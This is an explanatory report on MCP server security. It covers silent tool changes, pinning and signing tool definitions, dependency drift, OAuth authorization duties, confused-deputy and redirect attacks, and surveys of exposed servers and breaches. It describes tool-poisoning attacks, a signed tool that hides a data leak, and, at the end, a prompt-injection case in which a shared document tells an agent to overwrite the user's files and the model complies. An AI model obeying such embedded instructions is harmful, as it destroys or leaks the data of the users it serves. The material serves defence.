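Those percentages are totals over the study periods, so they don't show how often a reviewer should look again. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* tracked registry descriptions for 89 days and concludes that nobody has yet measured how often the tools on running servers need rechecking. It also found that a reviewer who concentrates on entries that have changed before will miss too many others.

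### Is change a warning sign?

Kraishan also obtained source code for 14,353 servers and searched it for eight kinds of weakness, using 31 text patterns. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42).

A text pattern can show that a line of code looks risky, but often not whether it is. Kraishan therefore checked 294 findings by hand and judged 56% of them correct. This share, called precision, varied widely between weaknesses:

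| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to network connections without authentication | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Accepts unspecified versions of a dependency | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Could run commands supplied by an outsider | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Has broader rights than it needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
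| Handles passwords or keys carelessly | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Passes the caller's credential on to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |

After this correction, the share of servers with a high-severity weakness falls from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of these servers are too open to the network, which Kraishan attributes to the default settings of common templates and frameworks. One person did all the checking, so nobody else reviewed the doubtful cases.

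The link between silent changes and severe findings is a correlation. Kraishan attributes both to careless development. Project size may also contribute, because a large and busy project has more to change and more code that could match a pattern. The comparison of silent changes didn't adjust for size, which was the strongest predictor of a severe finding in a separate model. Checking for silent changes is therefore an easy way to choose servers for closer review, but a silent change is weak evidence of the vendor's intentions.

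Popularity was a weak guide to security. The number of stars GitHub users had given a project was almost uncorrelated with its number of findings. When Kraishan held size and age constant, popular servers had lower odds of a severe finding, but they also tend to be larger, which raises those odds. The scanner flagged severe weaknesses in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers. The rate was highest, at 18.6%, in the second-least popular tenth, so it didn't fall steadily as popularity rose.

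Kraishan found no overt tool poisoning in these 14,353 servers and calculates from this that at most 0.027% of servers contain it. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so it apparently had no tool description to search for most servers.

### The case for letting vendors change freely

Vendors have good reason to oppose a rule that every change needs fresh approval. When somebody finds a security hole in a remote server, the operator can fix it for all users at once. If each user had to approve the fix first, the hole would stay open for everyone who missed or ignored the request. Local servers already have this problem, because users who don't update remain exposed to ordinary vulnerabilities. `postmark-mcp` was an exception, since users who hadn't updated avoided the malicious release.

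Servers also change as the products behind them gain features. Postmark says its genuine MCP server offered four tools at its introduction and 24 about a year later. A customer who approved the original four may well want the other 20.

Frequent changes cause problems even when nobody means any harm. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote servers in working order fell from 72.7% to 52.0% within twelve weeks, and attributes the decline mainly to incompatibilities that arose as the software changed. A company that relies on a server every day therefore has reason to want advance notice of changes, apart from the risk of an attack.

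The argument from speed applies mostly to code. A security fix usually changes a server's code but not the names, descriptions or parameters of its tools. A host could accept such fixes without asking and request approval again only when a tool definition or remote address changes. Kraishan similarly recommends that the registry treat a remote server's move to a new network host as a breaking change that requires renewed consent.

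Vendors modify their tools so often that asking users about every edit to a definition would still produce many prompts. Hosts could make each review quicker by showing only the words that changed. In a company, one administrator could review changes for everyone. Vendors can help by releasing urgent fixes separately from new features, so that nobody has to accept new tools to get a fix.

This compromise would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because the attacker changed only the code. For a local package, somebody can compare each new release with a record of the approved one, such as a digest, or rely on a directory that reviews updates. Users of a remote server have no copy of the code to compare.

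## What can pinning and signing prove?

Pinning means recording what was approved and then refusing or flagging anything different. It lets a user or company detect many changes even if the vendor doesn't announce them and the host doesn't ask the user again. The record is often a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the approved data. If the data changes, so does the digest. Pinning can show that a tool definition or program is the same as before, but not who made it, which requires the vendor's signature.

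### From a tool definition to a digest

The definition of the specification's `get_weather` tool, for example, reaches the client as JSON, a text format for structured data. Two programs can write the same JSON differently, such as with the fields in another order, which would change the digest but not the meaning. The client therefore has to put the definition into a fixed form before computing the digest.

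One standard for this is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and settles how to write numbers. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a proposal for signing MCP messages and tools, explains why numbers matter. JavaScript writes 1.0 as 1, whereas Python keeps the decimal. In the fixed form, the main parts of the weather tool's definition become a single line:

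```
{"description":"Get current weather information for a location","inputSchema":{"properties":{"location":{"description":"City name or zip code","type":"string"}},"required":["location"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_weather"}
```

The client then applies SHA-256, a public function that turns any amount of data into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same digest, and even a small change gives a very different one. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. It is also impractical to write a malicious description with the same digest as a harmless one.

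When the user approves the server, the client stores the digest with the server's address and the tool's name. The next time it lists the tools, it recalculates the digest and compares the two. If the vendor has changed "current" to "hourly", the digests differ, and the client can refuse the tool or ask the user. An added invisible character would also change the digest, though a person reading the description would miss it.

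The digest doesn't show what changed. A corrected typo and a new rule about emails both produce a mismatch, so a client also has to keep the approved text to show the user the difference. DataStax, a database company, uses a program called toolprint to record every tool definition's digest in a file. When a definition changes, the software build fails and developers can review the changed words.

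### Changes that leave the digest the same

A digest covers only the fields that go into it. Sharif's draft includes the tool's name, description, input schema and author's web address, but not its output schema or annotations. A vendor could therefore relabel a tool that deletes files as "read-only" without changing the digest. Including the complete definition is safer, since poisoned annotations sometimes succeeded in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

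The draft also leaves a gap for new tools. A client that has no digest for a tool's name stores the one it receives, so if an approved server adds a tool, the client can accept it without asking. To prevent this, the client also needs to pin the list of tool names. It could compute one digest for the whole list, but that digest would change if the tools arrived in a different order. Since the July 2026 revision, servers should return their tools in the same order each time, according to Model Context Protocol, but a client can sort the list itself instead of relying on this.

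The client should also compute the digest itself. In Sharif's scheme, the server sends a digest alongside the signed definition, and the draft's verification steps have the client compare that digest with the stored one, but not recompute it. A client that followed the steps literally could accept a new description if the server signed the new text but sent the old digest.

None of these precautions helps when a remote server's code changes but the definitions it returns don't. A weather server that starts passing locations to an advertiser still returns the same definition, so the digest matches.

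*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes to narrow this gap with a tool definition that can include a digest of the API contract, a formal description of the requests that the service behind the tool accepts. A change to the contract would then require a new version and fresh approval. But passing locations to an advertiser doesn't change the contract, and a dishonest vendor can leave the old digest in place even if the contract changes. The paper describes a wallpaper tool that starts uploading the user's financial documents without changing its version number. The proposed scheme would miss that too if the vendor left the definition and contract unchanged.

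### Corelight's pinned servers

Users of a local server have a copy of its code, so they can pin that as well. The simplest way is to name an exact version in the command that starts the server. Chi shows how to do this with several common launchers in *Pin your MCP server versions*. Tests at Corelight, a network security company, suggest that naming a version is often not enough, although Chi calls it the entire fix.

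*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports what James Lagermann of Corelight found in the company's lab. An administrator's workstation ran an MCP server that its configuration pinned to one release. Over five weeks, the configuration and the server's version number stayed the same, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

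The cause was the launcher, `uvx`, which downloads and runs Python packages. A package typically lists the other packages it needs and the versions it accepts, and `uvx` chooses among those versions when it builds the server's environment. The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version and digest of every dependency, but `uvx` didn't use it. Most launches reused an environment that `uvx` had built earlier, but the workstation had still accumulated 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days.

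Each rebuild can pick up a malicious release that is online for only minutes or hours. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. A malicious release could have done a lot of damage on Corelight's workstation, where the MCP servers had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week.

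Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or whenever someone installed the server or built its container image. The sample is small and not random, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. But the weakness comes from how common launchers work, so any server started with one can have it.

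### Lock files and container digests

Corelight fixed the problem on five servers by pinning each to a commit (an exact state of its source code), installing it once from a lock file with digests, launching it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and each one's list of installed packages always matched its list from installation day.

Even a narrow range of acceptable versions is a poor substitute for a lock file. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes attackers who published malicious code as patch releases, the small updates that such ranges usually allow.

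Another option is a container image, which packages the server with its dependencies and system libraries under a single digest. Users should pin that digest rather than a tag such as "1.2", because the publisher can move a tag to another image. The digest doesn't cover anything the container downloads after it starts, so an image that runs `uvx` at startup still has Corelight's original problem.

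Frozen code goes out of date. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, including some important for security, were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks his own servers for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A company that pins servers has to assign someone to do this. Some catalogues do part of the work. Docker pins the servers in its catalogue to particular commits, and AI agents and people review each update.

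### Whose key is it?

To sign data, a vendor creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. The vendor uses the private key to compute a signature over the data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the data hasn't changed since somebody with the private key signed it.

The client still has to find out which public key belongs to the vendor. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that hosts could ship with vendors' keys, look keys up in a trusted registry or rely on certificate authorities, as web browsers do. In Sharif's draft, a "trust authority" issues the vendor a passport that ties the vendor's key to a web address. The authority must first check that the vendor controls that address at the draft's higher trust levels. Any organisation can run such an authority, and each client decides which ones to accept.

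All of these methods require the user to trust whoever vouches for the key. An authority can confirm that a key belongs to whoever controls a domain, but that domain may not belong to the company the user has in mind.

If nobody vouches for a server's key, a client can trust on first use, which means accepting the key it first receives and flagging later changes. This helps only if the first contact was with an honest server. Pinning version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` and its dependencies would have kept users from getting the backdoor in version 1.0.16, but anyone who first installed the package after that release would have pinned the backdoored version.

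Someone who steals a private key can sign malicious tools, and clients will accept those tools until they detect that the key is no longer valid. Under Sharif's draft, clients at the highest trust level must check whether the authority has revoked a passport and reject it if they can't get an answer. Cached answers last five minutes by default. Clients at lower levels normally skip the check, so a stolen key keeps working with them until the passport expires. The draft's example passport is valid for six months.

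Selling a project doesn't invalidate its signatures either. The buyer can take over the old key or obtain a new one for the same domain. Because the draft's tool digest doesn't include the signing key, a client that only compares digests won't notice a new key if the tools stay the same. This spares users a prompt when a vendor routinely replaces its key, but it also means they don't learn of a new owner.

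### The proposals and their status

ETDI, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in June 2025, has the vendor sign a tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The client verifies the signature and asks the user to approve each new version, as well as any change made under an old version number. In a variant based on OAuth, an identity provider vouches for the tool with a signed token. Bhatt and colleagues built a demonstration with a version of the Python software kit. They acknowledge that ETDI will be useful only if vendors and clients adopt it broadly.

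SEP-1766, a proposed change to the MCP specification, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. MCP Hangar is software that companies use to control their agents' MCP traffic. Its *ADR-004* (2026) reports that the proposal was still open on 1 May 2026 and that Hangar's developers had decided not to wait for it. They chose to have an administrator approve each digest because they considered accepting the first one automatically a security risk. Each company can choose whether a mismatch leads to a log entry, a warning or a block.

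Sharif's MCPS would sign every message as well as each tool definition. When a definition changes, clients by default alert the user at lower trust levels and reject the tool at higher ones. Sharif first submitted MCPS to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in March 2026 as an individual draft, which anyone may submit. The current version dates from 21 August and expires in February 2027. It still has client and server agree on security settings during the opening handshake, which Model Context Protocol retired in July, so the draft needs further changes to work fully with the current protocol.

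A provenance attestation, used across the software industry, is a signed statement of who built a package, from which source and how. Sigstore is a free system for making and checking such signatures. A build service proves its identity, receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, signs the package's digest and enters the signature in a public log, so the project doesn't have to guard a long-lived signing key. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what an attestation should contain and grades how well the build process resists tampering.

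Both npm and PyPI support attestations, and publishers can also attach them to container images. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) notes that malicious packages forced both registries to adopt stronger signing and publisher checks. An attestation for `postmark-mcp` would have named the engineer's source repository, not Postmark's, which could have alerted anyone who looked. But an attestation for the malicious release would have been just as valid if the engineer had built that release from the same repository. Attestations also don't cover dependencies that a launcher chooses later.

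| Proposal | Data it covers | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Signed tool definition, version and permissions | Client | Research proposal with a demonstration |
| SEP-1766 | Digest of each tool | Client or gateway | Not among the accepted proposals |
| MCPS | Signed messages; signed name, description and input schema of each tool | Client and server | Individual Internet-Draft |
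| Provenance attestations | Signed digest, source and build details of a package or image | Installer, catalogue or deployer | In use for packages generally; outside the MCP specification |

In late November 2026, no accepted or final proposal on the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) list was devoted to signing tools or publishing their digests. Shen and colleagues had pointed out in March that MCP gives clients no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since it was approved.

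They also recommend a log of all tool changes that operators can add to but can't delete from. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a log of individual tool requests, each of which the system checks against a signed record before it runs the tool. A shared log of tool definitions could reveal that an operator has given one customer a malicious definition from the start, because that customer's digest wouldn't match everyone else's. Pinning can't reveal this because the customer's digest never changes.

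### What hosts do today

Some hosts already pin definitions, even without a standard. In company workspaces, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of a custom server's tools after an administrator approves them, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. The administrator can later refresh the list and see what changed in existing tools, while new tools stay off by default. But ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators of changes, so they may learn of one only when a tool call fails because the server no longer matches the snapshot.

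ChatGPT also uses snapshots for public plugins. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez complained that a small edit to a tool description hadn't reached users. The reply was that the developer had to submit a new version for review. The snapshot protects users from unreviewed descriptions, but it doesn't freeze the code on the vendor's machines.

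Claude takes the opposite approach to connectors in its directory. Vendors change their tools by updating the server, without resubmitting it to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* says Claude picks up the new tools at the next connection.

Windows may end up with the strictest rule. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a plan to require signed code and fixed tool definitions for servers in the Windows registry. The company's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* describes a pre-release version in which a server's tool list must exactly match the list in its package. If the vendor signs that package, the signature ties the definitions to the local code, but that code can still call a remote service that changes.

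Coding agents often have looser approval checks. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, they ask only once whether the user trusts a folder's configuration files, which can include commands that start MCP servers. Users can add a separate scanner such as MCP-Scan, which *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists as offering tool pinning.

### How many prompts would pinning cause?

Strict pinning prompts the user about every change, and most changes are legitimate. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* gives enough data for a rough estimate. The company, which sells monitoring of such changes, tracked 2,517 connectors for six weeks in May and June 2026. It counted 1,686 new tools, 1,127 rewritten descriptions and 664 changes to the inputs that tools accept.

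Suppose an employee uses 20 connectors that change at this average rate, and each of those 3,477 changes would have caused a separate prompt. The employee would then see:

3,477 ÷ 2,517 ÷ 6 × 20 ≈ 4.6 prompts a week, or about 240 a year.

In a company with 500 such employees, that makes about 120,000 decisions a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 10,000 is malicious. Each employee would see a malicious change about once every 42 years, and approving without reading would be the right decision for nearly all the other changes. Employees would be unlikely to keep reading carefully.

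If one administrator decided for the whole company and spent five minutes on each change, the same 240 changes would take 20 hours a year. Keeping new tools off until somebody asks for them, as ChatGPT does in company workspaces, would cut the number of prompts by nearly half, to about 120.

Connectors vary widely around the average. About 63% of them didn't change during the six weeks, while PromptArmor recorded 310 changes of various kinds for Datadog alone. A company that uses mostly stable connectors would see far fewer prompts. The estimate also leaves out changes to code, which nobody outside the vendor can count for a remote server.

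### A signed tool can still leak data

A matching digest shows that pinned data has not changed since approval, and a valid signature shows that the data came from the holder of a particular key. Neither shows that the data was harmless to begin with. A vendor can sign a poisoned description, and a client that pinned it at first contact will keep it unchanged. Sharif's draft therefore warns clients not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

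*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a signed tool can still leak data. The tool it tested read text from documents as advertised, but hidden code also kept documents from earlier calls and added them to the next request to a text-recognition service. The agent's policy allowed the tool to contact that service, but not to send it those documents. The tool leaked data in all three trials with signature checks and a pinned publisher key.

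The researchers then added MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that controls which files and internet addresses a tool may use. It blocked direct transfers to an address outside the policy, but not the leak through the approved service. MCPGuard-Dynamic isn't designed to control which documents go to an approved address, so the leak wasn't caused by a fault in the program.

Aun and colleagues propose running each call in a disposable copy of the tool that is given only the data its destination is allowed to receive. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, whereas the other defences they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. The method needs correct rules about which data may go where, and doesn't stop a tool from sending harmful commands to a service it is allowed to use. It also requires the deployer to run the tool, so it doesn't help with a server that the vendor operates.

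### Could a remote server prove which code it runs?

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and issue a signed statement containing a digest of the code they loaded there. The processor's manufacturer vouches for the signing key. This is called remote attestation, and it could extend the "same bytes" claim to a remote server. The client would compare the digest with one the vendor has published, ideally with a provenance attestation that links it to source code somebody has reviewed. Apple uses a similar approach in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from its devices.

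This works only if the encrypted connection ends inside the protected area, because otherwise the operator could read the user's data before it gets there. The client also has to trust the processor, and researchers with physical access to such machines have broken their protections. The operator or its cloud provider normally has physical access.

Even a perfect attestation wouldn't show that the code is trustworthy, or cover the other services it sends data to. Each update would also change the digest, so someone would have to approve the new one. Remote attestation would suit a small server with public code and few updates, such as a converter for confidential documents, much better than a wrapper around a large cloud service, where most of the code would remain outside the protected area. Neither ETDI nor MCPS includes remote attestation.

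## What must a server do under the authorization rules?

Authorization lets a remote server check its callers, so that each one reaches only the right account, with only the rights its user has granted. MCP's authorization rules build on the current draft of OAuth 2.1, which lets users grant access without giving an application their password.

### One login from start to finish

Suppose a user wants an AI application to read documents kept with a storage company that runs a remote MCP server. The application's client requests access to the documents, which the MCP server guards. An authorization server, run by the storage company or another firm, logs the user in and issues an access token, a string of characters that the client presents as proof of permission. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) notes that the application doesn't need a long-lived key, since these tokens soon expire.

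The client first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it with a 401 error and gives the address of a document that names its authorization server. The rejection can also list the permissions the request needs, which OAuth calls scopes. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification page that sets out these steps, uses the scope `files:read`.

The client then registers with the authorization server, identifying the application and giving the address to which the user's browser should return after login. Next, the client opens the login page in the browser. This request contains the scope, the address of the MCP server and a value computed from a random secret the client has just generated.

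The user logs in and sees a consent page, which should make clear which application wants access and what it could do. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code. To exchange this code for an access token, the client must reveal the random secret. This protection, called PKCE, stops somebody who has only intercepted the code from using it.

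The client attaches the token to every later request. The server checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and includes the necessary scope. It also checks the token's audience, which is the service the authorization server issued it for.

If the user later asks the agent to save a document, `files:read` doesn't allow it. The server can reply with error 403 and name the scope `files:write`, and the client can send the user back to approve it. Starting with a narrow scope sometimes means an extra visit to the consent page, but a token stolen before the user approves `files:write` can't change anything.

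### The server's own duties

Authorization is optional in MCP. If a vendor supports it on a remote server, the 2026-07-28 revision recommends following the official rules, which include these duties for the server:

| What the server does | Status |
|---|---|
| Publishes a document naming its authorization server | Required |
| Checks every token, including its audience | Required |
| Accepts no token meant for another service, and passes none on | Required |
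| Answers an invalid or expired token with error 401 | Required |
| Recognises that a broad scope can include a narrower one | Required |
| Names all the scopes a request needs in one reply | Recommended |
| Doesn't ask clients to request long-lived access | Recommended |

The rules let the vendor choose the scopes. If a vendor defines a single scope that covers reading, writing and deleting, a user can't grant one of these permissions without the others.

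A server can properly run without a login when its data is public. The weather server from the earlier examples has no accounts to protect, and a login would only create a record of who asked about which town. Its operator still has to limit how often strangers can call it and make sure none of its tools can do harm.

Vendors can't assume that their software library performs the required checks. The MCP project published five security advisories about its official TypeScript library on 20 October 2026. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that one flaw let servers accept tokens issued for another service. To fix it, the vendor has to install the update and change a setting. Another flaw could deliver one client's answers to a different client, and fixing it requires changes to the vendor's own code. Neither flaw affects servers that communicate only through standard input and output.

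### What clients and authorization servers must do

The client must name the MCP server when it requests a code and again when it requests a token, so that the authorization server can set the token's audience. It must send the token in a request header, never in a web address. It must also keep refresh tokens confidential. These let it get new access tokens without another login. The authorization server must implement OAuth 2.1 and publish the details clients need to find its login and token addresses.

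An AI application may use dozens of authorization servers, and one of them could be malicious. Suppose a user connects a server run by an attacker, and the attacker's login page redirects the browser to the storage company's real login page. The user recognises the storage company and approves. But the client is still set to finish the login with the attacker's authorization server, so it sends the storage company's authorization code there, along with the PKCE secret.

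Issuer validation is meant to prevent this. Before opening the browser, the client must record the authorization server's identifier, called the issuer. If the reply contains an issuer, the client must check that it exactly matches the recorded one. In the example, the client has recorded the attacker's identifier and the reply contains the storage company's, so the client stops before sending the code.

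This protection has a gap because authorization servers are advised, but not required, to include their issuer. If an authorization server omits it and hasn't announced support for including it, the client proceeds without it. According to the Model Context Protocol, a future revision will probably make the issuer compulsory.

Model Context Protocol's list of changes also specifies that a client must use the credentials it receives at registration only with the authorization server that issued them, and must register again if the MCP server switches to a different authorization server. Otherwise the client could send one company's secret to another.

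Many clients have so far used dynamic client registration, in which a program gives a name and a return address and immediately receives an ID. This is convenient when the client's maker and the server's vendor have never dealt with each other, but nothing stops a malicious program from calling itself ChatGPT. The new revision keeps the method only for compatibility. Clients that still use it must now state whether they are web or native applications. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this lets authorization servers check each type differently.

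The recommended replacement is a client ID metadata document. The application's maker publishes this document online, listing the application's name and permitted return addresses, and the document's web address serves as the client's ID. The authorization server fetches the document and checks the request against it. An impostor can't edit a document on another company's domain but can publish one on its own domain, so users still need to check who is asking. Desktop applications commonly use a return address on the user's own computer, and the document can't show which program is waiting there.

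An optional extension, enterprise-managed authorization, lets a company's administrator make these decisions for everyone. An employee signs in once with the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. If company policy allows the MCP server, the identity provider issues a signed statement that the client can exchange for an access token, so the employee doesn't see a separate consent page. The administrator can block a server in one place, although existing tokens may work until they expire. The extension works only if the vendor's authorization server supports it.

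### Why a server must not pass a token on

An MCP server often has to call another service on the user's behalf. The specification forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the client, even though that would be the simplest way to make the call. It also forbids the server from accepting tokens meant for other recipients.

Suppose one vendor runs a calendar server, another runs a mail server, and both rely on the same authorization server. A user connects an agent to both. If the mail server checks only that a token is genuine and unexpired, the calendar vendor can send it the user's calendar token and read the user's mail. Because the token identifies the right user, the mail server can detect the misuse only by checking the token's audience, which is the server it was issued for.

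A service that accepts forwarded tokens has to give up this check. It also can't tell from the token whether the client or the intermediate server made the call, which makes misuse harder to trace. Anyone who breaks into the intermediate server gets tokens that work on both that server and the service. Token forwarding seems to be rare, judging by Kraishan's scan of source code.

The proper design uses two tokens. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server for the note-taking service Notion. The client has a token for the MCP server, and the server separately obtains a Notion token to call Notion for the user.

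### The confused deputy

A server with two tokens holds rights at the second service that its callers don't have. If an outsider can trick the server into using those rights for the wrong party, the server becomes a confused deputy, a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Suppose a user has connected a server to an online notebook and approved it there. An attacker registers a new client with the server, gives a return address on the attacker's website and sends the user a login link. When the user clicks it, the server forwards the browser to the notebook under the one ID it uses for all its clients. The notebook has a record of the user's earlier approval, so it skips the consent page. The server treats this as consent to the new client and sends a code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now read the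 user's notes through the server.

The server can prevent this by showing its own consent page for each new client before forwarding the user. The notebook can't do it because it can't distinguish between the server's clients.

Zhou and colleagues found a related flaw in a real server for managing databases. During the login to the second service, the server sent the client's return address through the user's browser and didn't check whether anyone had changed it. An attacker could substitute another address, send the link to a user and receive the code after the user approved. The researchers recommend that servers store the return address themselves and send only a random reference through the browser.

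### Local servers

Under the specification, local servers should take credentials from their environment instead of using the OAuth procedure. In practice, the user often creates a key on the service's website and pastes it into the host's configuration file. Invariant Labs stole this kind of file in its first experiment.

This arrangement has no consent page to limit the server's access to the account, so the server can do whatever the key allows, often until the user revokes it. A vendor can tell users how to create the narrowest key that works, such as a read-only key for a tool that searches documents. Even a narrow key doesn't limit what the program can do to the machine it runs on.

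### How many remote servers ask for credentials?

Zhou and colleagues published the first large survey of logins on remote servers in May 2026. They used two search engines for internet-connected systems to collect 28,715 candidates, then sent each a handshake to see whether it answered as an MCP server. This left 7,973 live servers. In a random sample of 100, they found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

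| Access to the tools | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data, so the first figure isn't an estimate of how many servers are dangerous. One was a company's customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

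Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested what servers do when a stranger calls them. Padilla searched eleven sources, including code repositories, server catalogues and public records of web certificates, in four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026, and confirmed 640 servers. A program with 34 test modules then examined 414 of them, sending harmless inputs to their tools and checking for signs of weakness.

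Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. This is a poor guide to remote servers in general, because the tests excluded servers that refused the first request, including any that strictly enforced a login. Servers with a fixed token or key also count as lacking OAuth. In the only round for which Padilla reports the figure, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential.

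The study also found that 687 tools across the 640 servers offered to run commands on the server's machine without requiring a credential. Padilla identified them mainly from their names, descriptions and parameters, so some may run only in a sealed-off test environment. Padilla also confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the maintainers. One, which the maintainer has since fixed, let a crafted search query change the command sent to the database. Requiring a login would have reduced the number of people who could try this, but it would not have fixed the code.

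Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Much of the open access in both studies probably comes from experiments that developers put online and forgot.

Padilla recommends that MCP's software libraries require OAuth on remote servers unless the vendor deliberately turns it off. This seems sensible, because the vendor of a public weather server could turn it off with very little effort, and the requirement might have protected the customer database, whose owner never meant to leave it open.

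### Flaws in 119 login systems

A server that has a login can still implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues looked for nine kinds of flaw in 119 servers with OAuth, using their own accounts and stopping before they reached anyone's data. Every server had at least one:

| Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|
| Anonymous clients can register any return address | 114 |
| Login works without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
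| Consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| Login accepts a return address that the client hadn't registered | 28 |
| Login accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Server omits PKCE when logging in to a second service | 12 |
| Server doesn't protect a return address sent through the browser | 7 |
| The same code works twice | 6 |
| Value linking a reply to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |

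The paper reports 325 confirmed flaws, but these counts add up to 335. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

How the researchers chose the servers matters more. They started with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, because they could test those without arranging access to each by hand. They then removed duplicates, broken servers and servers that companies had restricted to their own staff. The remaining 119 are not a random sample, and selecting for dynamic client registration made the most common flaw much more likely to appear.

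That flaw also doesn't let an attacker into an account directly, because the attacker has to get a user to follow a link and approve the login. A consent page that shows the return address gives the user a chance to notice, but 72 of the servers had no such page. Flaws can be more serious in combination. On one server for managing documents, an attacker could replace a legitimate application's return address and leave out PKCE, so one approval by the user would have given the attacker access to the account.

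Most of the flaws are in the authorization server, which a vendor may rent from another firm. The vendor can still choose a better one, require PKCE and turn off open registration. Nine of the reported vulnerabilities have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, and seven of those nine concern open registration.

### The Mittwald breach

The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. On 7 November 2026, the company disclosed that an attacker had exploited a flaw in the server and compromised 56 customer projects. Citing the disclosure, Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the attacker went undetected for eight days.

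According to Mittwald's timeline, summarised in *Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026), the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October and exploited it on 27 October. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched the server off. The attacker had read customers' session tokens, which show that a user has already logged in. David (2026) points out in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that someone with a stolen token doesn't need the password. Each token gave access to every project its user could reach.

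Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. It told anyone who had used the server after 27 October to assume an attacker had access, and to replace the credentials stored in their projects for databases, mail accounts and other services. The company suspects the attacker used AI tools because some steps were only seconds apart, but ordinary scripts can work that fast too.

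By 13 November, Mittwald had not explained the flaw, and the server was still offline. It was unclear whether the flaw was in the company's own code or in an MCP library, so nobody outside the company could tell which authorization rule, if any, the server had broken. Customers had connected to the genuine server of a company that already hosted their websites, so checking the vendor's identity would not have protected them. Pinning the tool definitions probably wouldn't have either.

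Narrower tokens could have limited the damage. Cornelißen advises customers of similar services to check whether they can restrict a token to one project or to read-only access. Restricting a token works only if the server doesn't also hold a broader one for the same customer, and customers usually can't see whether it does.

A vendor's server can also expose data without a stolen token. IBM published a security bulletin about a flaw in HashiCorp's server for Terraform, a program for managing cloud infrastructure. In one mode, the server could expose data to the wrong session. HashiCorp gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could switch to another mode or limit the server to a single trusted customer.

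### Misuse of a valid token

Suppose the storage company's login has none of these flaws, and the user has granted both `files:read` and `files:write`. The agent opens a document that a stranger shared with the user. The document contains an instruction to overwrite the user's other files, and the model follows it. Each request has a genuine token with the right audience and scope, so the server carries it out.

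OAuth establishes that the user gave the application permission to write files, but it can't show that the user wanted a particular file overwritten. Padilla's study leaves out attacks that misuse this permission because they target the AI application, and a test of the server's login would not reveal them.

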